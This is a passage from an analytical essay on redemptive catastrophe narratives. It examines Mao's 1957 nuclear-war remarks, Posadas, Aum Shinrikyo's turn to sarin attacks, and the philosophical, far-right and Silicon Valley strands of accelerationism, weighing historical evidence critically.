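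The Communist leaders risked their own lives as well as other people's. The Nazis locked up thousands of party members within weeks of taking power. They arrested Thälmann in March 1933 and shot him after eleven years in prison. The leaders would hardly have stayed so exposed if they had understood the danger. But most of those who died because of Nazi rule had no part in the KPD's calculation.

### What Mao said in Moscow

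On 18 November 1957, a few weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Mao spoke to a closed conference of Communist parties in Moscow. He spent most of the speech arguing that the socialist "East Wind" was now stronger than the capitalist "West Wind", then turned to nuclear war near the end. Mao (1957), in *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong’s Speech*, guessed that such a war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, then said he thought this estimate was too low. He called this "very scary", but said that even losing half "would not be that bad", because the enemy would have imposed the war. He said he had told Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, that the surviving half would live in a wholly socialist world and that the population would recover within fifty or a hundred years.

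Mao's stated reason for not minding too much was that the other side would have started the war, but that would not reduce the number of deaths. The consolation lay in what he told Nehru, for which he had some historical grounds. In a speech published earlier in 1957, he pointed out that the First World War had led to the Soviet Union and the Second to a socialist camp of 900 million people, and he predicted that a third would add several hundred million more. But neither of the earlier wars had destroyed most of the cities and farmland that the victors would need.

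In the same speech, Mao called for fifteen years of peace, to be sought by "all means". He said that in that time the Soviet Union would overtake the United States and China might overtake Britain, after which nobody would dare to fight them. He discussed nuclear war as the worst case and didn't say that socialism required it. His remarks resemble a redemptive catastrophe narrative because the war leads to a better world, but they don't quite fit because he thought there was a safer way to reach that world and preferred it.

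Chinese writers repeated the claim in April 1960 in *Long Live Leninism!*, an article in the party journal *Red Flag*. The text, in the Marxists Internet Archive's *Sino-Soviet Split Document Archive*, supports a ban on nuclear weapons and opposes any war begun by the capitalist powers, because it would demand enormous sacrifices from ordinary people. If those powers started one anyway, the article predicts, it would destroy them and not mankind, and the sacrifices "would be rewarded". The victors would quickly build a civilisation thousands of times higher than capitalism "on the debris of imperialism". This is more optimistic than anything Mao said in Moscow, where he dwelt on the number of dead.

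### The quarrel over his words

By 1963 the Soviet and Chinese governments were attacking each other in public. In August the Soviet Union signed a treaty with the United States and Britain that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. China, which was trying to build a bomb, denounced it. Soviet writers accused the Chinese leaders of being willing to reach socialism through a nuclear war that would kill hundreds of millions of people. The *People's Daily*, the Chinese party's newspaper, called this a slander against Mao in a reply quoted by Taiwan Today.

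The Soviet Government's *A Reply to Peking* (1963) argued mainly that the estimate of deaths served to justify a policy, since a government that expected "only" half of mankind to die could risk war for the sake of the other half. It added that the dead would be mostly workers and peasants, and that no one could quickly build a higher civilisation out of radioactive rubble. It also quoted a Chinese pamphlet that applied the idea of "the worse, the better" to massacre, declaring it an "inexorable law" that the more people reactionaries kill, the stronger the revolution becomes.

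Two of its stories concern small countries. A Czechoslovak journalist pointed out to Tao Chu, a member of the Chinese Central Committee, that a nuclear war might wipe out all thirteen million of his people. Tao Chu reportedly answered that small socialist countries would have to put the interests of the whole camp first. Another Chinese official, told that nobody in Italy would survive, is supposed to have said that other peoples would remain. If these stories are true, the narrative's elect had shrunk to exclude entire socialist nations. But they come from a hostile government in the middle of a quarrel with China, and Soviet leaders cared how that quarrel looked. In *Comments of N.S. Khrushchev*, Khrushchev (1963) complained to his staff that a draft statement on China had sunk to a "low level of bickering", and said this was what the Chinese wanted.

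The Chinese government answered that Mao had been addressing people who thought a nuclear war would end mankind. It quoted him as saying that even in the worst case, with half of humanity dead, the survivors would live in a wholly socialist world. In the same speech, by its account, he said that China wanted peace, and would "clench our teeth" and postpone construction if someone forced a war on it. The Soviet Government replied that Mao had really said "let us first have a trial of strength", and accused the Chinese of doctoring the speech.

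The archival record supports Moscow's version of the wording. In it, Mao says that if war comes, China will stop construction and "try [our] forces" first. The document records the interpreter's Russian, though, and is probably the same one that Soviet officials used in 1963. It shows that they quoted their own files honestly, but it cannot settle what Mao said in Chinese. Mao also revised the speech himself, and his edited Chinese text of the *Speech at a Meeting of the Representatives* survives, so he may have softened the wording afterwards.

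The Chinese had the better case about what Mao's words meant. The Soviet Government asked where and when the Chinese leaders had ever spoken of beating capitalism by any means except war. Mao had spoken of other means in the same speech the Soviet Government was quoting, when he compared steel output and asked for fifteen years of peace.

### Bluff, belief and conduct

The Chinese reply contains the best argument for reading Mao's words as deterrence. It said the important question was whether "to offer resistance or to surrender" in the face of American nuclear blackmail. China had no nuclear weapons in 1957, and Mao said in Moscow that it had only grenades and relied on the bombs of its "elder brother", the Soviet Union. An enemy that thinks such a government is terrified can win every confrontation by threatening it, but the threat is much weaker if the enemy believes the government would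 fight on after losing hundreds of millions of people. Mao therefore had reason to say roughly what he said whether or not he meant it.

The setting suggests that Mao was not merely bluffing. A threat only deters an enemy who hears it, and he was speaking in private to allies, some of whose countries would have been among the first destroyed in a nuclear war. He had made the same argument to Nehru, who wasn't threatening him. He may have wanted to make the Soviet leaders bolder, because he thought Washington frightened them too easily. He may also have believed the argument and found it useful.

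Mao's conduct is better evidence. In 1950 he sent troops into Korea against the United States, which could have used nuclear weapons on China. On 23 August 1958 his artillery began shelling Jinmen, an island just off the Chinese coast that the rival government on Taiwan held with American support. Both times he took a serious risk of war with a nuclear power. But he ordered his gunners not to fire on American ships, and on 6 September his premier, Zhou Enlai, offered to resume talks with Washington. The next day Khrushchev warned President Eisenhower that an attack on China would be an attack on the Soviet Union. In October Mao wrote to thank Moscow warmly and said he was fully confident of Soviet help if war came. By 1963 the Chinese government maintained that nuclear war had never been likely in 1958 and that the Soviet leaders had spoken up only once they knew this. The dates give this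 some support, though Mao's letter suggests he was glad of the protection at the time.

So Mao ran larger risks than Khrushchev liked, and then kept them from growing. He may have had other motives for the shelling, such as testing how far the United States would go for Taiwan or rousing the country for the Great Leap Forward. None of these episodes looks like an attempt to start the war he had told his comrades they could survive. In July 1963 his government called for the complete destruction of all nuclear weapons (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*). That call was also a convenient way to attack the test ban, so it proves little about his intentions.

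Khrushchev shared Mao's belief that socialism would replace capitalism everywhere, but he gave up the older Marxist doctrine that war between the great powers was inevitable. Craig, in a study of how Marxists dealt with nuclear weapons, traces this change to the late 1950s. In the threshold model's terms, Khrushchev and Mao agreed on the value of the renewed world but disagreed about the losses and the chance that anything worth having would follow.

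The hopeful part of Mao's Moscow speech came closest to causing mass death. He forecast that China's steel output would rise from about 5 million tons a year to 40 million or more in fifteen years. Within months he replaced that timetable with a much faster one, which according to the Soviet Government was 80 to 100 million tons in five years. Targets like these drove the Great Leap Forward and its famine.

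### Posadas and the inevitable war

J. Posadas was the pen name of Homero Cristalli, a trade-union organiser from Buenos Aires who led the Latin American wing of the Fourth International, the federation of parties loyal to Trotsky's ideas. Michel Pablo, who led the federation after the Second World War, expected a war between the capitalist and communist powers that would turn into a worldwide revolution. He set out this view in *Capitalism or Socialism? The Coming World Showdown* (Pablo, 1952). Posadas broke away in 1962, formed his own Fourth International and made nuclear war central to its teaching.

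He starts from the premise that no ruling class gives up power peacefully. He argues that capitalist governments will lose ground as revolutions spread, and will use their weapons before they lose everything. Posadas (1979), in *Війна та ліквідація капіталістичної системи у світовому масштабі* ("War and the Liquidation of the Capitalist System on a World Scale"), writes that preparation for war is inevitable and that capitalism will go to war "on the threshold of revolution". The war may break out at any moment, because its timing depends on the growth of the social crisis and not on whether the armies are ready. On this account, every success for the revolution brings the war closer, and the war could be prevented only if those successes stopped.

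Posadas also thought that humanity would get through a nuclear war. In *Війна це не кінець світу* ("War Is Not the End of the World"), Posadas (1972) calls the war an atomic "puddle", something to step across. He says that people ask what will happen before, during and after it, and how humanity will behave, and he insists that this concern is not fear. His answer is to keep to class analysis and trust the proletariat. This is more a statement of faith than an argument, and he doesn't explain here what workers would eat after a nuclear exchange, or how they would organise themselves without cities, transport or hospitals.

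Of the communists in these episodes, Posadas best fits the definition of a redemptive catastrophe narrative. His account included a doomed order, a disaster that had to come first, a class that would inherit the ruins, and a socialist world at the end. In the early 1960s he also urged the Soviet Union to strike first. This follows naturally from fatalism, because if war is certain, starting it does no additional harm, and the side that moves first may lose less. But the argument depends on war being certain, and the nuclear powers have avoided such a war for more than sixty years since. A Soviet government that had taken his advice would have killed hundreds of millions of people to pre-empt a war that did not happen.

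The Soviet Union ignored Posadas. He had small groups of followers in Latin America and Europe, some of whom influenced MR-13, a Guatemalan guerrilla movement, for a few years in the 1960s. His followers never governed or came close to obtaining a nuclear weapon. Posadas died in 1981 and is now best known for an essay suggesting that visitors in flying saucers must come from a socialist civilisation. He still has readers, and in 2024 the editors of the Ukrainian magazine *Nuclear Volunteers* translated both texts on war.

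Posadas very probably believed his doctrine, since he repeated it for almost twenty years and had little to gain by exaggerating. But he never had to decide whether to act on it, and nobody can tell how firmly he would have held it if he had been asked to order a nuclear launch. Mao did have to make real decisions about war, but he also had reasons to sound fearless whether he was or not. His allies had to plan around what he said without knowing if he meant it, while other governments could ignore Posadas. In June 1959 the Soviet leaders went back on a promise to give China a sample atomic bomb. The reason they gave was that they were negotiating with Washington over nuclear tests, but Mao's speech in Moscow, which they had heard in person, may also have influenced them.

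## Aum Shinrikyo's turn from averting Armageddon to causing it

Posadas predicted a nuclear war but never had the means to start one. Shoko Asahara, the leader of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo, began by promising to prevent such a war. Less than three years later he ordered his followers to commit mass murder. Aum is therefore a rare case of people trying to cause the catastrophe they had predicted. But its best-known crime, the attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, was also meant to keep the police from raiding its buildings.

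Asahara, born Chizuo Matsumoto in 1955, was a partially sighted acupuncturist who opened a yoga school in Tokyo with about fifteen followers in 1984. By 1995 Aum claimed about 10,000 members in Japan, according to *In the Wake of Aum* (Shimazono, 1995). About 1,100 of them had left their families to live in its communes.

### From prevention to survival

Asahara said that in 1985 the god Shiva had appointed him to lead the armies of the gods and build an ideal society, and at first he was optimistic about it. The Tokyo District Court's judgment on Asahara dates his plan for preventing war to a sermon of 16 July 1987. He said that if Aum produced 30,000 truly enlightened people who spread out across the world, their spiritual energy would make nuclear weapons pointless. In a book the following month, he warned that nuclear war would certainly break out between 1999 and 2003 unless Aum had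 at least two branches in every country by 1993. At this stage his followers were working to prevent a disaster. In 1988 he announced plans for model villages with their own schools and clinics.

The plan had a numerical target, so its failure was easy to see. By October 1989 Aum had about 380 commune members, and Shimazono reports that only 52 people had reached even an early stage on the way to enlightenment. In a book published in May 1989, Asahara wrote that Armageddon was now unavoidable. He claimed that Aum could still limit the deaths to a quarter of the world's population, but that his plan was behind schedule and a lower toll was no longer possible.

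In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament. They all lost badly, and he blamed fraud in the count. That April he gathered about 1,270 people on the remote island of Ishigaki, after prophesying that a passing comet threatened the world. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, he announced there that Aum could save only its own followers and that mass destruction was needed to purify the world. This made his teaching a form of catastrophic millennialism. In a sermon printed in May he told members that they could not stop what was coming, and promised them a nuclear shelter.

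### The order of April 1990

Although that sermon implied that its listeners would sit out the war, the court found that Asahara had told a gathering of more than twenty senior followers around April 1990 that Aum would now kill people all over the world. He said the election had been a test, and that it had shown peaceful teaching could not save the world. The killing was properly a job for the gods, he said, but they would not be able to spare the right people, so Aum had to do it and leave its own children alive. His followers made an attempt that spring, but it killed nobody.

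This finding changes the usual chronology. Shimazono, writing in the months after the subway attack and relying largely on Aum's publications, traced a gradual shift from preventing the war to surviving it in 1989–90 and then to fighting in it in 1992–94. Ordinary members probably did meet the ideas in that order, but the leaders adopted the policies of surviving the catastrophe and causing it within weeks of each other.

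The plans for mass killing then lapsed. The court found that Asahara did not speak of them from about August 1991 until the autumn of 1992. He toured abroad, appeared on television and won some sympathy from scholars of religion. In November 1992, he told university audiences that nine out of ten people in the civilised countries would die in wars over the next few years, and told followers privately that they were about to begin again. He also moved up the predicted date of the final war, from 1999 to 1997 and then to 1995.

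Asahara stopped talking about the world's destruction for a year, which is odd for someone who thought it had to happen. Shimazono suggests that he revived the prophecy because people were leaving the communes and few were replacing them, so the group needed a new sense of purpose. Shimazono admits that this is largely conjecture and lists other possible causes, including the Gulf War and Asahara's liver disease.

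### How killing became a good deed

Asahara justified killing with the idea of *poa*, a Tibetan Buddhist term for guiding the consciousness of a dying or dead person to a better rebirth. In a sermon on 4 January 1987 he said that a disciple who killed on his guru's orders could earn merit, because the guru would know that the victim's time had come. But he also said it was safer to keep the ordinary Buddhist precepts, including the one against killing. He was more direct on 24 September 1989, when he described a man who would go to hell if he lived out his life and said that an enlightened person who killed him first would benefit them both.

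In the threshold model, believers can discount the losses of the wicked. *Poa* goes further by counting death as a gain for the victims, which makes L negative. A believer who values the present at 60 and the renewed world at 100 must be 60 per cent sure of renewal if the deaths count for nothing, but only 40 per cent sure if they count as a benefit worth 20. Asahara also taught that everyone outside Aum was gathering bad karma just by living in the material world, so an argument for killing one sinner could extend to almost the whole population.

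Asahara first applied it to individuals who threatened him. In the autumn of 1988 a follower named Terayuki Majima died during ascetic training, and Aum's leaders hid the death. Shuji Taguchi, who had helped dispose of the body, later wanted to leave, and followers strangled him in February 1989. The court found that Asahara was angry because Taguchi had threatened to kill him, and afraid that Taguchi would reveal Majima's death. In November six followers murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. Asahara thought Sakamoto's work would damage Aum and its election campaign.

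At least one of the killers seems to have believed the religious justification. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor, said he had felt elated when Asahara chose him for what he called a "salvation mission".

### Scientists and doctors

Nakagawa was one of several senior members with professional training, along with a heart surgeon, a lawyer and science graduates. Aum deliberately recruited such people. From September 1991 its science division built an airship, a hovercraft and walking robots to persuade science students that the group had advanced technology. The machines only had to look convincing. The court mentions one graduate student in organic chemistry and another in physics among those who joined. Asahara's university lectures in 1992 had the same purpose.

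In an interview quoted in Tokyo Weekender's *On This Day in Japan*, Fumihiro Joyu, a Waseda University graduate who became Aum's spokesman, said Asahara appealed to recruits by telling them that in an ordinary company they would be part of the crowd, but with him they would "go down in history" as saviours. Joyu said he had begun to doubt Asahara's claims by 1989, but he stayed.

These recruits' technical training did not stop them from accepting claims they could have checked. Aum claimed in its publications that a university medical school had found a secret in the DNA of Asahara's blood. About thirty followers drank the blood after donating at least a million yen each. When a magazine asked the school in 1989, it replied that it had done no such research. Aum's own doctors could have asked the same question, but Aum taught its members to treat doubt as a spiritual fault. Shimazono quotes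 a text for new members that has them repeat, "My doubts are illusions caused by earthly desire". People trained this way could keep solving technical problems competently without ever questioning the purpose of the work.

A scientific education does not reliably protect people against beliefs like Aum's, and a few specialists can give a leader capabilities that most prophets have lacked. The case does not show that scientists are unusually prone to such beliefs, because Aum sought them out and the evidence includes no comparison between recruits and the many students who heard the same lectures but did not join. Many members, including some senior ones, apparently did not know about the weapons programme.

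### Matsumoto and the Tokyo subway

On 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin, a nerve agent, in a residential district of Matsumoto. *Other Violent Incidents*, from Japan's Ministry of Justice, gives the toll as eight dead and about 140 injured. On 20 March 1995, members attacked trains on three lines of the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,800 by the ministry's count, which covers everyone who received payments under a relief law for Aum's victims. Earlier court rulings counted seven deaths in Matsumoto and twelve in Tokyo.

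Both attacks served Aum's immediate interests. Worldwide Religious News' *Breakdown of district court ruling on Aum guru Asahara* reports the court's finding that Asahara ordered the Matsumoto attack to murder a judge hearing a civil suit involving Aum, and that he also meant to kill other residents. The Japan Times' *Key cultist sentenced to die for role in two sarin attacks* (2000) also reports a ruling that the Matsumoto attack was meant to disrupt the suit, which local residents had brought.

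In early 1995 the police were preparing to raid Aum over a kidnapping and its suspected chemical weapons. The court found that Asahara and his aides planned the subway attack in a limousine two days beforehand, believing it would thwart the raids. The trains they chose ran to the government district, where the National Police Agency had its headquarters. Takaji Kunimatsu, then head of the agency, later said in an interview reproduced by CESNUR, a research centre on new religions, that shortly before the attack the police had received a tip that Aum might try to disrupt their plans. The police still carried out the raids on 22 March.

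### Whether prophecy drove the violence

Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist who interviewed former members, called his 1999 book on Aum *Destroying the World to Save It*. He told Lawrence Shainberg, in an interview for the Buddhist magazine *Tricycle*, that Aum wanted to cleanse the world of its defilement by destroying it, and believed that only then could a purer people arise. This belief is an almost pure example of a redemptive catastrophe narrative. Several former members described the same vision to Lifton, in which cities burned and fell into the sea while a small group of Aum's followers went on meditating in a quiet corner.

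Lifton accepts that the March 1995 subway attack was an improvised response to the coming police raid. He says Aum had planned a far larger attack for that November, which Asahara hoped would set off a third world war. On this account, the raid explains when and where Aum struck, but not why a religious group had prepared to kill on such a scale.

The murders of Taguchi and the Sakamoto family and the attack on the judge can be explained without apocalyptic belief. Each targeted someone who threatened the group, as an ordinary criminal gang might have done. The best evidence for Lifton's view is Asahara's order of April 1990. Asahara faced no imminent police raid at that time, and killing people around the world would not have hidden any crime. He may have wanted revenge for the election, since the World Religions and Spirituality Project describes the attempt that spring as a punishment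 for Tokyo's voters. But that motive does not explain a plan to kill people in other countries too and leave only the chosen alive.

Ian Reader, a British scholar of Japanese religions, puts more weight on problems that already existed inside Aum. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project, whose account draws heavily on his work, Asahara was frustrated in the autumn of 1988 that his disciples were not becoming enlightened quickly enough, and began having them beaten to make them practise harder. Majima's death, the cover-up and Taguchi's murder followed. All this happened before Aum faced serious outside opposition, and before Asahara announced that Armageddon was unavoidable. Reader's *Globally Aum* (2012) also identifies Aum's inability to win a large following as a significant factor in its turn to violence.

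Lifton thinks the danger was present from the start because Asahara was always a megalomaniac, who broke down when he began to lose control of the group. Radicalisation Research's *Destroying the world to save It*, a review of Lifton's book, criticises him for paying little attention to how Aum's history shaped its actions. The dates support Reader on the prophecy, because Asahara gave up on saving everyone only after his plan had begun to fail and his followers had killed. They give Lifton some support on the doctrine of killing. The World Religions and Spirituality Project traces the violent meaning of *poa* to the crisis over Majima's death, but the court quotes Asahara using the word in that sense more than a year and a half earlier.

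The two accounts are compatible on most points. Asahara had a justification for murder before he had particular victims in mind, and the group's failures then gave him motives to use it. The belief that the world had to be purified probably explains why the group went from killing a handful of opponents to trying to kill entire populations. It is uncertain how far Asahara himself believed this. Lifton thinks he was both a con man and a believer. Asahara blamed his disciples and mostly refused to cooperate with the court. The Japan Times Weekly complained in an editorial, *The guru's role in murder* (2004), that his trial had left the question of motive largely unanswered.

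### Why Aum cannot support a general rule

Several other Japanese religions of the period also taught that an apocalypse was near, including Agonshu, to which Asahara had once belonged. Shimazono points out that most of them reached some accommodation with society, and that secluded groups such as monastic orders rarely attack outsiders. Apocalyptic belief was therefore not enough to produce Aum's violence. Shimazono thinks Aum differed because it combined seclusion with a drive to expand rapidly, under a leader whose power nobody could check.

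Aum coerced its ordinary members, so their obedience is poor evidence of what they believed. People who entered the communes gave Aum all their property and cut off contact with their relatives. In January 1994 Asahara ordered a young man to strangle another member while senior followers held the victim down, and from that year Aum locked up members who tried to leave. After the leaders' arrests in 1995, between 80 and 90 per cent of the members left. The Japanese Ministry of Justice's *White paper on crime 2004* (2004) reports that prosecutors sent 189 people to trial. That is about 2 per cent of the membership Aum had claimed in Japan.

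Officials and scholars nevertheless generalised from Aum. Reader describes how American security agencies came to expect future terrorism to be religious, apocalyptic and chemical. In July 1995 Philip Wilcox, the State Department's coordinator for counterterrorism, said that more such attacks were now likely. A few specialists disagreed, including David Rapoport, who thought conventional weapons were still the main danger. Since the hijackings of 11 September 2001, experts have debated whether Aum had led the United States to underestimate simpler methods.

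Lifton (2000), in *No End Is Near for Mass Cult Violence*, compares Aum with the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, a Ugandan group that had just lost more than 900 members in a mass killing. He says both were "forcing the end", a phrase for violence meant to hasten the Messiah's return. But the Ugandan group destroyed itself in the hope of going to heaven, whereas Aum's leaders planned to kill outsiders and survive. The comparison is also limited to groups that ended in mass death, so it leaves out those that expected Armageddon and hurt nobody.

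## Accelerationism in theory, in far-right violence and in Silicon Valley

Aum's leaders meant to destroy society and leave their own followers to rebuild it. Militant accelerationists, most of them neo-Nazis, have much the same plan, except that they want a race rather than a religious community to do the rebuilding. They share the name "accelerationism" with a school of philosophy and with technologists in Silicon Valley who want AI built as fast as possible. In *The no-human future*, Lê (2026) complains that the word now covers two movements that "could not be more contradictory", and that neither has understood the philosophy.

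The cultural theorist Benjamin Noys coined the term "accelerationism" in 2010 to criticize theorists who wanted to make capitalism more extreme, a position he summed up as "the worse the better". According to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, leftists adopted the term first, then neo-Nazis, and by 2022 some people in Silicon Valley. These groups disagree about what should speed up and whether anything has to collapse.

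| Version | What should speed up | Must the present order collapse? | Who inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Land's | Capitalism and the machines it produces | Yes, along with human control | Machine intelligence |
| Left accelerationism | Technology, redirected to common ends | No | Everyone |
| Militant accelerationism | Social breakdown | Yes | A white ethnostate |
| Effective accelerationism | AI and other technology | No | Humanity, or its AI successors |

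### Marx, Deleuze and Guattari

In *On the Question of Free Trade*, a speech in Brussels in January 1848, Marx supported free trade although he expected it to make workers poorer. He argued that wages tend towards the minimum that keeps a worker alive, so cheaper bread would soon mean lower pay. As capital grew, machines would replace skilled workers, small manufacturers would go under, and economic crises would become more frequent. British factory owners had blamed the tax on imported corn for their workers' poverty. Once the tax was gone, Marx thought, the workers would see that their real enemy was capital. He concluded that free trade "hastens the social revolution" and supported it "in this revolutionary sense alone". German Communists later reasoned about Hitler in a similar way.

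Earlier in the speech Marx had mocked John Bowring, a free-trade politician, for telling ruined hand-loom weavers that their suffering was temporary and good for the nation. Marx seems to ask the same sacrifice of them for a different cause. His best defence is that he thought workers would lose under any policy. He said tariffs only help a country build large industries, which then depend on the world market anyway. If the misery is coming regardless, hastening it does little extra harm, as in the fatalist's version of the threshold model. Engels explained Marx's position in these terms in 1888, saying that the revolution was inevitable and would come soonest under free trade. Britain kept free trade until the early 1930s without a revolution, and real wages rose a great deal.

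In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari noted that the economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market, and asked whether revolutionaries should instead go further into it. They used the word "deterritorialization" for the way markets detach people and things from fixed places and customs, as when a peasant leaves the village to work wherever the pay is best. They wrote that perhaps there had not yet been enough of it and revolutionaries should "accelerate the process", but they didn't say what would happen to the people living through it.

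### Nick Land's runaway machine

Nick Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, turned their tentative question into a doctrine. Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, explains it in terms of feedback. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a thermostat switches off the heating in a room that is too warm, while positive feedback amplifies the change. Land thinks trade and industry amplify each other in this way, because trade pays for machines, the machines make more goods to sell, and the profits pay for better machines. In his account, this loop continues whether or not people benefit. He writes that it "grows in order to grow" and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

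In Nick Land's view, capitalism keeps producing more intelligence because competition rewards whatever solves problems fastest, and most of that intelligence will eventually be artificial. Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* quotes a 1993 essay in which he called the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that builds itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* quotes his blunter forecast that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Land does not expect governments to prevent this. He argues that deliberation takes time and that the process leaves less and less of it, so people will agree to act too late.

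The argument has a gap, because positive feedback usually stops when it runs out of something it needs. Land's own example, a hydrogen bomb, burns through its fuel in an instant. He also defines capital as whatever keeps social change accelerating, so it is true by definition that only capital can do this, and difficult to find evidence against him.

His record as a forecaster is mixed. In 1995 he told *The Guardian* that a big upheaval was coming in 1996, and he and his colleagues later hoped the millennium bug would cause one. By the 2010s he was blaming the delay on progressives, who in his view dominated Western institutions, much as Nongqawuse's followers blamed the people who had kept their cattle. He was more accurate about AI. In 1994 he preferred neural networks, which learn from data, to programs that engineers write rule by rule, and neural networks later became the dominant approach.

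Whether Land's account is a redemptive catastrophe narrative depends on what counts as redemption. Triple Ampersand (2019) argues that Land is a millenarian because he prophesies an annihilation and welcomes it as satisfying a human desire. The present order perishes in his account, but no group of people survives to inherit anything, and in 2017 he called the process "inherently nihilistic", with no purpose beyond itself. Lê reads him as attacking people's vain belief that the universe revolves around them, which a superior machine would disprove. That reading gives a reason to find extinction instructive, but not to expect a better world after it.

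Lately Land has sounded more religious. He told Compact that AI had reached an "eschatological moment", and he now describes history as providence, in which God works through the devil. This view gives the catastrophe a new justification, since even evil serves a divine plan. In an October 2025 interview for Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, he said that optimism and pessimism "don't apply here" and recommended cooperating with the process instead of resisting it. Land welcomes the catastrophe but has done little to bring it about beyond writing.

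### The left version

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to separate technology from capitalism in *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), published on the website Critical Legal Thinking. The manifesto opens with "coming apocalypses", chiefly climate breakdown, followed by water and energy shortages and mass unemployment through automation. It presents these as dangers to prevent and doesn't make a better future depend on them.

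Srnicek and Williams accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration. They say capitalism moves quickly but always in the same direction, so people get slightly better gadgets every year but work no fewer hours. They ask what became of the three-hour working day that the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast in 1930. They propose taking over the existing system of factories, finance and computer networks and running it for other ends. They write that this system "does not need to be destroyed" and should serve as a springboard.

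Their example is Project Cybersyn, an attempt in Chile in the early 1970s to manage a socialist economy with computers. They want this kind of planning worked out in advance, and think it naive to trust people to invent a new economy after a revolution. Their medium-term goals are far from apocalyptic: a network of intellectuals modelled on the free-market Mont Pelerin Society, more popular control of the media, and a rebuilt alliance of workers. They also argue that technology would not be enough without political action. In Wessinger's terms, this is at most progressive millennialism.

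Land replied that the distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration was "wholly artificial", and that by 2017 left accelerationism had turned back into ordinary socialism. His first point depends on his own definition of capital. His second was a fair prediction about the label, which few socialists use today, though people can pursue the project of directing technology to public ends without it.

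### Collapse as a far-right strategy

Neo-Nazis were trying to hasten collapse long before they called it accelerationism. James Mason joined the youth wing of the American Nazi Party in 1966, when he was fourteen, according to Mere Orthodoxy. *Neo-Nazi Terrorism and Countercultural Fascism* (Sunshine, 2024) traces his book *Siege* to arguments among American neo-Nazis in the 1970s, when the party was splintering and one faction turned to terrorism. Mason concluded that neo-Nazis could not win power by recruiting the public and had to bring down the system. The book praises terrorists and serial killers. Few people read it until a new generation found it online in the 2010s, and it became what Sunshine calls the "bible" of groups such as the Atomwaffen Division.

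According to Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors extremists online, believers assume that society will collapse anyway and that violence can bring the collapse forward by setting people against one another. They expect the fighters "or their descendants" to build a white ethnostate after the resulting war. This reasoning contains all four parts of a redemptive catastrophe narrative, and the believers mean to cause the disaster themselves. Because their descendants may be the ones to build the new world, believers can die without expecting to see it.

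The word probably reached these groups through Land. In the 2010s he became a leading writer of neoreaction, an online movement hostile to democracy and equality, whose readers overlapped with the white nationalist "alt-right". *Militant accelerationism*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that several analysts think this was the likely route, and calls the ideas otherwise unrelated. Land and the neo-Nazis share a contempt for gradual reform, but he expects capitalism to dissolve everything, including nations and races, while they want one race alone to survive. American and British extremists were already trying to start race wars in the 1980s and 1990s, without drawing on French philosophy.

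On 15 March 2019 an Australian white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live. He pleaded guilty and received a life sentence without parole. Lê notes that he had posted a text with a section on accelerationism as a tactic, in which he argued that change comes out of crisis. So he held this belief before the attack, or at least wanted readers to think he did. It is harder to say how much the belief explains. The same text presented Muslim immigrants as invaders, and hatred of Muslims would be enough to explain his choice of victims. He may have broadcast the attack to provoke a wider conflict, but he may also have wanted to be famous.

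His effect on others is clearer. Terrorgram, a loose network of neo-Nazi channels on the messaging app Telegram, began in the months after Christchurch, according to ADL, an American organisation that tracks antisemitism and extremism. Its members urged one another to carry out similar attacks. According to ISD's *Dismantling digital terror* (2025), the network's leading figures got followers to do so, including in Slovakia.

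### How researchers judge its reach in 2025 and 2026

Kriner's *An Introduction to Militant Accelerationism* attributes dozens of terrorist attacks in the past two decades to the movement, but acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on how to define it. His organisation, the Accelerationism Research Consortium, defines it as tactics and strategies for worsening social divisions, often through violence, to hasten collapse. A count based on this definition includes people with quite different politics. The consortium's *When the Means are the End* gives the example of a pair from the anti-government Boogaloo movement who attacked security officers in 2020, hoping to start a civil war.

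The consortium also reports that lone attackers have committed 76 per cent of criminal accelerationist acts since 2011. The word "lone" can mislead. According to Longreads, police first took one teenager for a solitary gunman, but an investigation by ProPublica and *Frontline* found that members of an online network had spent a long time recruiting him.

Governments have broken up much of Terrorgram, but its ideas have survived. According to GNET, a research network based at King's College London, the United States designated three men connected with Terrorgram as terrorists in January 2025. Police have arrested alleged members in at least four countries, and in April 2026 a Danish court convicted a man whom GNET describes as Terrorgram's "main voice". In 2026 GNET researchers were also writing about a Spanish cell of The Base, another neo-Nazi group, and about militant accelerationists who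 had taken sides in that year's Iran war. Longreads quotes Jon Lewis, a researcher at George Washington University, as saying that the American administration has deliberately obscured the threat from domestic terrorism.

Europol, the European Union's police agency, finds that jihadism is still the most prevalent form of ideological terrorism, according to World Border Congress' *When violence shapes identities in a larger pool of perpetrators*. But accelerationist ideas increasingly influence the far right, mixed with personal grievances and nihilistic justifications for violence, according to a summary of Europol's findings by the security association ASIS.

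That mixture makes it harder to tell who holds the narrative. Renard and Clarke (2026) write that in online groups such as 764 and No Lives Matter, ideology is secondary if it is present at all, and violence is an end in itself. Members of these groups have no renewed world in mind. A recruit to a neo-Nazi network may pick up the talk of an ethnostate only after deciding to hurt somebody. Tech Against Terrorism thinks the doctrine has repeatedly pushed people into action, especially the young. That may well be true, but the evidence is mostly about people who acted and includes little about the many who read the same material and did nothing.

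### The thermodynamic argument of e/acc

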